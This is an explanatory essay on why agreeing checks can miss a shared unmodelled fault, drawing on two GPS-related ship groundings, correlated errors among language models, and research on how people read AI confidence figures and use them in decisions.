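The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9 with 1,509 people on board. It steered by GPS, which finds a position from satellite signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance and direction traveled, as measured by the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. This calculation ignores wind and current. Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot, and at 22:25 the next evening it ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles west of its intended track. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million.

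To check for bad positions, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning, compared the result with the receiver's position, and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 meters apart. This was a useful test while the receiver had satellite signals. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same gyrocompass and speed log. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) describes the results as "virtually identical", and the alarm never sounded. The autopilot also restarted its reckoning from each position it accepted, so the test could catch a sudden jump but was poorly suited to catching a slow drift.

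The officers had some reason to trust this alarm. When something blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes, the position on the screen jumped about and the alarm usually went off. But the loose cable produced a smooth, incorrect track.

The receiver did signal that it had lost the satellites. It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about 3 inches high, but it was on a chart table behind a wall, some 15 feet behind the officers' console. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. It also changed a bit in its data stream from "valid" to "invalid", but the autopilot's software did not read that bit. The autopilot's manufacturer had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions, whereas the receiver's manufacturer had it keep sending positions and used the bit to mark them as invalid.

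The officers' checks depended on the same GPS receiver, which had no antenna signal. Every hour they marked the ship's position on a paper chart using the GPS coordinates, and the map on the radar screen used them too. When the chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, he assumed it was that buoy. It was probably another one, which marked a wreck far to the west. The radar echo was independent evidence that something was there, but he used the GPS position to identify it. The next officer did not see the second buoy but told the master that he had, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master therefore had a chart, a map and two buoy reports that agreed, but all four relied on the same receiver.

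The ship also carried an independent source, Loran-C, which uses radio signals from stations on land. It showed the correct position when the officers checked it after the grounding. The autopilot could use either system but could not compare them. The navigator expected the two positions to be within a mile of each other near Bermuda and within about 500 meters near the American coast. A gap growing at half a knot would have passed a mile in about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared the positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with reports from fishermen who saw the ship some 16 miles off its route less than three hours later. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

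### What an agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a check. F is the proposition that some unmodeled factor affects the case, and "agree" means that the check agrees with the original estimate. In terms of odds,

odds of F after agreement = odds of F before × P(agree | F) / P(agree | not F)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the dispatcher thinks there is a 10% chance of ice on the robot's route, which is odds of 1 to 9. The second planner agrees with the first on 99% of trips with ice and 99% of trips without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1, so their agreement leaves the dispatcher's estimate at 10%. Agreement from ten more planners of the same kind wouldn't change it either.

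Suppose the dispatcher also has a sensor that detects ice on the ramp. It agrees with the planner's forecast 99% of the time on dry days, but only 2% of the time on icy days. If it agrees today, the likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.99, or about 0.02. The odds of ice fall from 1 to 9 to about 0.0022, and the probability drops from 10% to about 0.2%. If it disagrees, the ratio is 0.98/0.01 = 98, and the probability rises to 92%. A disagreement between the two planners would have left the probability at 10%, because they disagree on 1% of trips whatever the weather.

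Many checks fall in between. A check that agrees half the time when there is ice would lower the suspicion of ice to about 5%. Several such checks can lower it much further, but their ratios multiply only if their errors are independent when there is ice. Two sensors under the same layer of snow tend to fail together, so the second adds little evidence.

The ratio also varies by factor. For the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm, it was low for jumps in the satellite position and about 1 for a lost antenna. Years of uneventful voyages could not reveal this, because they give only P(agree | not F). To learn P(agree | F), someone has to introduce the fault or work through its effects on paper. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) concludes that a systematic analysis of what each component does when it fails would probably have exposed the weakness.

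### The same fault in 2023

The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes how the ferry *Marco Polo*, bound for Karlshamn in southern Sweden, ran aground twice in eleven minutes while its electronic chart was in dead-reckoning mode. The details come from the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, whose *MARCO POLO* (2025) traces the accident to 02:00 on October 22, 2023, when a software fault set the date in one GPS receiver back to March 2004. The electronic chart and one of the radars rejected the receiver's data, and each began dead reckoning.

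This time the alarms were loud enough, sounding repeatedly for ten minutes during a change of watch, but the crew acknowledged them without restoring the signal. After that, small markings such as "Dead Reckoned" were the main sign of trouble on the two screens. The electronic chart allowed for drift, but it used an earlier estimate of two degrees to starboard when the ship was actually drifting two to three degrees to port.

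The ferry passed on the wrong side of an island and hit a shoal. The master came to the bridge and checked the electronic chart, which showed the ship on its planned route. The radar also showed a position, but since 02:00 both had been calculating it from course and speed. He carried on toward the harbor and hit a second shoal. An hour later, he was still reporting 30 meters of water under the ship.

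A second GPS receiver had worked correctly all night. It fed the transmitter that broadcasts the ship's position, so an operator at a rescue center on shore could see that the ferry was aground. The radar was also independent, and it showed land on both sides as the ship went through the sound. The Nautical Institute notes that measuring two distances by radar would have given the true position.

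### Asking the same model again

Users of language models often treat repeated answers as a check. Sampling an answer ten times tests whether it depends on the random choices a model makes as it writes. If a model makes an arithmetic slip in one run out of five, ten identical answers are strong evidence against a slip. But a contract definition that is missing from the prompt is missing from all ten runs, and the model may give the same wrong answer each time, as the tests with shortened passages showed.

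*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well such agreement predicts a correct answer. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course put hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, drawing 50 answers per question. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, and still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.85 for a wrong answer, so near-unanimity was very weak evidence that the answer was right. In a smaller test of newer models, with 48 questions and ten answers each, the error rate at the same level of agreement fell from 37% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 42% to 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, which would make agreement look less useful than it is.

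Changing a question slightly can make repeating it more informative. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of questions. Part of its apparent confidence came from the order of the options, and more samples in the original order could not have revealed this.

But models repeat many errors even when the wording changes. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two sets of documents for each question about a mortgage application. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to err on the second set if it had erred on the first, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. *MortarBench* attributes most of the errors to consistent false beliefs. Differences in difficulty would also produce some of this pattern, since even a model that guesses will fail more often on both versions of a hard question. Either way, a matching second answer is weaker evidence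 that the first is correct than it seems.

### Panels of different models

A panel of different models, like an ensemble of classifiers, helps to the extent that its members make different errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula for the variance of an average of N votes. If each vote is right with probability p and any two have a correlation of ρ, then

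variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With independent votes, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. With correlated votes, it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. The panel is therefore worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes, and however many members it has, it can't be worth more than 1/ρ.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ on rough numerical estimates, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) on 568 forecasting questions, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) on judgments about which of two answers is better. The right-hand column shows the formula's result for each measured value.

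| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 estimates from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Forecasts from three people | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 |
| Judgments from six leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Weighting the votes differently can't recover information that none of the models had.

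Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that sharing a provider or a basic design makes errors more alike, but that accurate models share more of their errors even across different providers and designs. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. So as models become more accurate, agreement between them may become less useful for detecting the errors that remain.

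Pairing strong models with weaker ones brings in more independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones. This doesn't always make the majority more accurate, since the weaker models also add errors. To find models that fail separately, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' writing. Pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most. The relationship was fairly weak overall, so the measure is a rough aid to choosing a panel and can't guarantee that its members are independent.

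Panels can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models can identify correct reasoning better than models trained to grade each step. On six problems, though, all four of its models gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two were grading mistakes, but in the other four the models had made the same error for the same reason. In one, they all counted the revolutions of an accelerating object in the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536, so no rule based on agreement could have flagged the answer.

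A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting could not identify which one. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

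These correlations are averages over questions where the models had the same text but might have known different things. The correlation is likely to be stronger when the text lacks the deciding fact. Six models that read the distributor's reporting clause without the definition of "Trademarks" all lack the same evidence, despite their different training. One model that opens the contract's exhibit is more likely to find the error than all six together.

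### When a reviewer adds information

Self-review has the same limit. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same provider. A model reviewing its own answer is the extreme case. It can still catch a slip on a second reading if the deciding fact is in the text it is reading, as happened with the Open Library patch.

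To catch an omission, the reviewer needs evidence that would look different if the omitted factor were present. For the qutebrowser patch, Chromium's own list of settings or a run of the modified browser could have exposed a wrong name. For the antibiotic, the evidence would be a laboratory test for the resistant strain. The reviewer can be the same model as before, as long as the new evidence doesn't come from that model.

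New evidence can stop being independent if the reviewer interprets it in light of the first answer, as the chief officer did with the radar echo. It is safer for the reviewer to look up the setting's name, or read the test result, before seeing that answer.

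## What people think an AI's confidence figure means

A dispatcher who reads "95%" as the chance of arrival this morning has little reason to look for independent evidence about ice. Nobody knows how many people would read the figure that way. Most of the research covers related questions, such as what people think a percentage measures and whether they notice when a list of causes is incomplete.

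### One percentage, several meanings

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with its confidence given as a label or a percentage. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

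These readings lead to different behavior. Suppose a ten-sentence answer about a drug is marked "85%". A patient who reads this as the chance that the answer is correct knows that the whole answer could be wrong. A patient who reads it as the share of the answer that is accurate expects one or two wrong sentences and may look for them. Someone who thinks it measures fidelity to a source will trust the answer as much as they trust the source, and someone who thinks it proves that the system has checked the answer may do nothing more. If the patient takes a second drug and hasn't told the chatbot, none of these readings would prompt them to mention it.

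Eight interviews can show that these readings exist but not how common they are. Research on weather forecasts has larger samples. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey that asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that at least a trace of rain will fall on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like these. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common answer in those four cities was that it will rain for 30% of the time, and others thought it will rain in 30% of the area. Both answers treat rain as certain. A few people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists believed it would rain.

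Gigerenzer and colleagues blame misunderstandings of percentages on a missing *reference class*, the set of cases that a percentage is a share of. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of them thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

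Familiarity with such figures helps only a little. Dutch forecasters had used rain percentages since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam still misread them. Across the five cities, people who had spent more of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2). In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020) put the question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Only 23% chose the right meaning, while 47% thought the percentage was the share of the area that would get rain. Even among 144 experts at the national weather service, 23% got it wrong.

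How often people misread a forecast depends partly on the answers researchers let them choose from. When Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, in 1980 what a chance of rain meant, only 3% chose the share of time and 3% the share of the area. Most of the errors came from confusing rain at one place with rain somewhere in the region. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain why so few people chose time or area, since the two popular options were longer and more detailed than the others. Most of the Oregon respondents were also college students.

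People can sometimes use a percentage sensibly even when they misread it. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who chose the meteorologists' meaning, 54% for those who chose the share of time and 51% for those who chose the share of the area. A higher percentage is a reason to take an umbrella under all three interpretations. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* also cites research suggesting that non-experts can use probabilities in forecasts effectively. But this works only if the number rises and falls with the risk, and the robot's display shows 95% on both dry and icy mornings.

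Leaving the percentage out can also mislead people. Fleischhut and colleagues asked how often a summer thunderstorm forecast made a day ahead is a false alarm. The median answer was 4 times in 10, but the true rate was about 8 in 10.

People who know what kind of reference class a confidence figure describes may still misread the figure. A dispatcher could correctly read 95% as "95 out of 100 trips like this one" but assume that those trips are also icy. The planner's estimate treats trips as alike if they match in route, battery charge, wheel speed and pedestrians, whether or not there is ice.

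### How much an indicator changes people's minds

People say they want confidence information more often than they seek it. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least once a month. For health or medical advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. About 95% checked answers at least sometimes, mostly by searching online or reading the sources the chatbot provided. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods.

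Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw a screenshot of one conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The screenshot came in one of six versions:

- no indicator
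- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons plus a sentence that implied high or low confidence, such as a remark that plant experts agree

Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again. The effect size *d* below is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

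| Groups compared | Rating | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| High vs low confidence | Accuracy, before the reveal | 0.17 |
| Right vs wrong answer | Accuracy, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Confidence label vs percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.13 |
| Source icons vs percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Right vs wrong answer | Trust, before the reveal | 0.08 |
| Right vs wrong answer | Trust, after the reveal | 1.94 |

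Before the reveal, stated confidence affected accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither had much effect. Answers marked low confidence averaged 3.62, between "partially accurate" (3) and "mostly accurate" (4), while those marked high confidence averaged 3.77. If people had read 30% as the chance of a correct answer and believed it, they should have rated the answer much lower. The 3.62 average combines all the ways of showing confidence, but the effect of high versus low confidence did not differ significantly among them.

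Participants therefore gave the indicators little weight, which is some evidence that people don't simply take a confidence figure at face value. However, they had nothing at stake, saw only one static screenshot, and weren't asked what they thought the indicator meant. Their ratings don't show which meaning they had in mind, because a rating such as "mostly accurate" fits the share of an answer that is right better than the chance that all of it is right.

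After people learned whether the chatbot's answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust or overall impression of the chatbot. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence answer and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable because confident mistakes damage trust more. The difference is small, though, and may be partly because high confidence had initially raised trust, so it had further to fall.

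As with the robot's deliveries, one wrong answer doesn't show that a confidence figure was wrong. If the chatbot erred because it lacked a fact, finding out that the answer was wrong doesn't show which fact was missing either.

### Judging confidence from the text alone

Chatbots usually show no confidence figure, so readers have to judge an answer from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that measured how well 301 people did this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

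The models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell them apart, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants used to chatbots answering easier questions would expect higher accuracy.

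Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. The average AUC, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The phrases also had a strong effect. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They were reanalyzing existing responses, so nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

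The models in these experiments were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Newer models can be much better at judging their own answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence had AUCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, although each model made fewer than ten errors. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved the stated figure by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, so the figure depends partly on a prompt that the reader may never see. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks.

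Better wording would show readers more accurately how confident the model is, but that confidence would still be a conditional estimate. If a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer about the distributor's contract because it lacks a definition, wording that conveyed its confidence perfectly would make the reader 95% confident in the same wrong answer.

### Why people overlook what is missing

When an estimate omits a factor, the dispatcher sees nothing on the display to question. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) provides the classic evidence that people overlook missing causes. A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Participants saw a tree of reasons why a car won't start and estimated how often each was the cause. The full tree had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and, at the end,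 "all other problems".

Some participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to those three causes and 7.8% to "all other problems". People who saw the shorter tree should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimate for "all other problems" rose only about half as much as it should have.

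Later researchers have disagreed more about what causes this effect than about whether it exists. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of them but count them under a branch that remains, for instance by treating a bad starter motor as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

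It matters for the robot which of these explanations is right. Ambiguity would be the least worrying, because someone who counts a starter problem under "battery" has still remembered it, even if they put it in the wrong category. If credibility is important, a professional-looking display could make matters worse, because the dispatcher would assume that the engineers had thought of ice.

A fourth possibility is that people's estimates drift toward an equal share for each option. Fox and Clemen (2005) found that estimates for *n* possibilities drifted toward 1/*n* each, especially when people knew little about the subject. On a tree with four branches, this would pull the estimate for "all other problems" toward 25%, even if that branch now contained half of all the causes.

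The dispatcher's task is harder than the one in these experiments because the robot's display shows only a number, while the fault tree included a branch for all other causes. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because the participants were explaining a failure that had already happened, and the dispatcher has to judge whether one will happen.

To notice the omission, the dispatcher also needs to know that ice can stop the robot and that the planner ignores ice. The dispatcher could learn the first by walking across campus that morning, but not the second. According to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), people who make decisions with a model's help often don't clearly understand what information it has. The study found that prompting people to think about information the model lacks changed how they combined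 its output with their own knowledge, but didn't necessarily improve their predictions.

### Asking people to consider the unknowns

A simple question can make people think about evidence missing from their own judgments. In the first of three studies in *Known Unknowns* (2015), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues asked 134 students to answer trivia questions, state their confidence and list their reasons. The students then rated each reason from 1 (about something known) to 7 (about something unknown). Those whose reasons were more about unknowns were no less accurate, but their confidence was about 3 percentage points lower for each point on the scale. Low confidence might itself have made them think about unknowns, so the other two studies were experiments.

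In one study, 254 students answered questions with four options. Before giving their confidence, some had to list two pieces of missing information that would help them answer. Others had to list two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right, a standard remedy for overconfidence.

| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
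| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |

Considering the unknowns reduced overconfidence by 8 points. About half of the reduction came from lower confidence. The rest came from a higher score, and that increase may have been due to chance.

The last study had 250 participants and used randomly selected questions with two options. Considering the unknowns lowered overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, while considering the alternative lowered it from 4.5 to 3.4, but the difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant. On subjects where people were normally overconfident, considering the unknowns lowered overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. It made little difference on other subjects, which suggests that the prompt doesn't just lower confidence on every subject, although the evidence for this difference between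 subjects was borderline.

Such prompts work only for what Walters and colleagues call *retrievable* unknowns, which a person would recognize as relevant if asked. An analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons may forget to ask about enriched uranium, and a prompt can remind them. If the analyst has never heard of enriched uranium, the unknown is *unretrievable* and no prompt will help. Ice is retrievable for most dispatchers. The missing definition of "Trademarks" might be retrievable for a lawyer but not for a warehouse manager.

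The participants were also judging their own answers. A dispatcher who considers the unknowns has to think about what someone else's software leaves out, but may list only things the dispatcher doesn't know, such as whether the recipient is at home. Walters and colleagues did not test whether the prompt helps there.

### An experiment that would test the misreading directly

The evidence so far is indirect. People read percentages in several ways and give too little weight to missing causes, so they may often mistake a conditional estimate for an unconditional one. But the chatbot experiment suggests that they may discount such figures heavily. A direct test would keep the figure the same and change only what people know about its scope.

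Participants could play the dispatcher, each seeing a photograph of the ramp, dry or icy, and a display reading "95%". A third would see only the figure, a third would also learn that the software accounts for ice, and the rest would learn that it does not. Everyone would then estimate how many of 100 parcels would arrive on time in the conditions shown. Asking about 100 parcels specifies the reference class, which the rain forecasts did not specify.

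The important comparison is between the three groups that see ice. Let C be the average estimate when people know that the software covers ice, L the average when they know that it leaves ice out, and B the average when they see only the bare figure. Then

misreading = (B − L) / (C − L)

The result is 1 if people treat the bare figure as though it covered ice and 0 if they treat it as though it did not. If C were 92, L were 60 and B were 84, the result would be (84 − 60)/(92 − 60), or 0.75. The formula is useful only if C is clearly higher than L. The groups that see a dry ramp are a check, because their estimates should be about the same whatever they know about the software. If telling people that the figure ignores ice lowered their estimates for the dry ramp too, it would be making them distrust the robot in general.

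After giving their estimates, participants would say which factors they thought the software included. This question has to come last because it might make them think of ice. Some people who give a high estimate will wrongly believe that the software accounts for ice, and telling them that it doesn't should be enough to correct the mistake. Others will know that it leaves out ice but still answer 95, because they do not apply that fact to the figure.

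The experiment would be large but feasible. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% probability takes about 390 people in each. The six groups would need about 2,350 people, fewer than half as many as in the chatbot experiment. Another group could list two pieces of information the software might lack before seeing the icy ramp and the bare figure. This would test whether the prompt from Walters and colleagues works for someone else's model.

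A photograph of ice makes the missing factor unusually obvious, so the experiment would probably understate how often people misread a figure when they have to think of the factor themselves. Repeating the experiment with working dispatchers would also be worthwhile, because the mechanics noticed more of what was missing from the fault tree than the other participants did.

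## How operators act when shown a system's confidence

A dispatcher who misunderstands "95%" might still make better decisions with it than without it, just as people can misread a chance of rain and still carry an umbrella on the right days. Several trials have tested this by showing some operators more about a system's confidence than others. The results mostly favor showing it, but most of these trials tested the system on the kind of task it was designed for.

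### Displays that improved decisions

In an early trial, described in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing in flight. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence continually updated. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

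Those pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it wasn't working. The aircraft's behavior gave them evidence besides the system's confidence estimate while they still had time to act on it. A dispatcher gets that kind of evidence only after the robot has left.

The pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability had the same kind of information as a dispatcher whose display reads 89.5% every day. The trial therefore shows the value of a confidence figure that changes with the situation.

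Israelsen and colleagues describe a larger trial with the doughnut truck, in which 255 people recruited online looked at randomly generated maps and decided whether to authorize or cancel each delivery. They earned money for successful runs, paid a heavy penalty if the gang caught a truck they had sent, and paid a light one for canceling. Suppose that a success earns g, a capture costs L and a cancellation costs c. If the truck gets through with probability p, sending it is worth pg − (1 − p)L on average, and canceling is worth −c. Sending it is the better choice when

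p > (L − c) / (g + L)

A heavy penalty for capture makes this threshold high, so the supervisor has to distinguish very good prospects from fairly good ones. Supervisors who saw reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the solver completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more. Israelsen and colleagues interpret this small increase in trust as a sign that the reports gave people realistic expectations rather than simply impressing them. They mention no hazard in the simulation that was missing from the truck's model, so the supervisors were probably using the reports in conditions the model covered.

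*Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that seeing an AI's confidence helped people follow its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

### A robot that did not follow its own plan

The grid study by Conlon and colleagues came closer to testing a confidence estimate that omits a factor. Its 155 participants, also recruited online, had to get a simulated robot past obstacles, debris and craters to a goal. They could see only the area around the robot and the squares it had already explored. At any time they could drive by hand, switch to automatic control or abort the mission. They began each task with 5 bonus points and lost 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move by hand, which gave them a reason to use the automation when it worked.

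Conlon and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of two kinds of report. *Informed* reports gave the robot's confidence, based on 100 simulated runs, as one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". *Random* reports gave one of these labels chosen by chance. Each participant had a robot that drove either well or badly under automatic control, and did some tasks without a report. Participants did not know which kind of robot or report they had, and all of them had practiced with a robot that drove well.

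Tasks with informed reports ended in failure significantly less often than tasks with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22. But their chi-squared of 19.8 for 904 tasks corresponds to a V of about 0.15, which is closer to a small effect. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did about eight of them. People also aborted more missions when they saw a report, so some of the failures they avoided were aborted missions rather than successes.

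To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared the robot's moves with the participant's:

control proportion = (robot moves − participant moves) / (robot moves + participant moves)

A task with 30 automatic moves and 10 manual ones scores 0.5. People drove by hand more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when the report was better. They tended to do this whether the report was accurate or randomly labeled.

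The most relevant condition here combined informed reports with a robot that drove badly. At each step, the robot followed its plan with probability 0.5 and otherwise chose among its four moves at random. Because a random choice matches the plan a quarter of the time, the robot departed from its plan on 37.5% of its moves. The reports, however, came from simulations in which the robot always followed the plan.

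Suppose the robot spends five moves on squares next to a crater. Each move has a 12.5% chance of taking it into the crater (0.5 × 0.25), so it falls in about 49% of the time. In the simulation, the robot can enter a crater only if debris pushes it there, so on a route without debris all 100 simulated runs would succeed and the report would be "very good". The random moves are therefore an unmodeled fault. They change which action the robot takes, whereas ice, which the simulation also omits, changes what happens after it acts.

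Conlon and colleagues do not report separate results for this condition. They compare informed reports with no reports across both kinds of robot, and good driving with bad driving across all kinds of report. Informed reports could therefore help overall while harming the people with the faulty robot. Suppose they cut failures from 30% to 10% with robots that drove well but raised them from 50% to 55% with robots that drove badly. With equal numbers of each, the overall failure rate would still fall from 40% to 32.5%.

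The existing data might settle this. If the groups were of equal size, about 39 people received informed reports about a faulty robot, and they did roughly 155 tasks with reports and 155 without. At best, this sample could detect a difference of about 16 percentage points in the failure rate.

Unlike a dispatcher, these participants had some protection because they could see the robot wander off course and take over. They noticed when a robot drove badly and rated their trust in it about one standard deviation lower, while informed reports made no significant difference to trust. It is still unclear whether a "very good" report made people slower to take over.

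### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Other researchers have deliberately shown people wrong confidence figures. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI's accuracy was 70% throughout, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right 65% of the time.

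Two experiments each had 126 participants. In the first, participants did ten practice tasks without learning the right answers. In the second, they learned the answers, the AI's overall accuracy and whether its confidence was too low, about right or too high. Everyone then did 30 more tasks without feedback. In the table, misuse is the researchers' measure of following wrong advice, and disuse is that of rejecting right advice. Gain is the increase in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's answers.

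| Average confidence shown | Told about calibration? | Misuse | Disuse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

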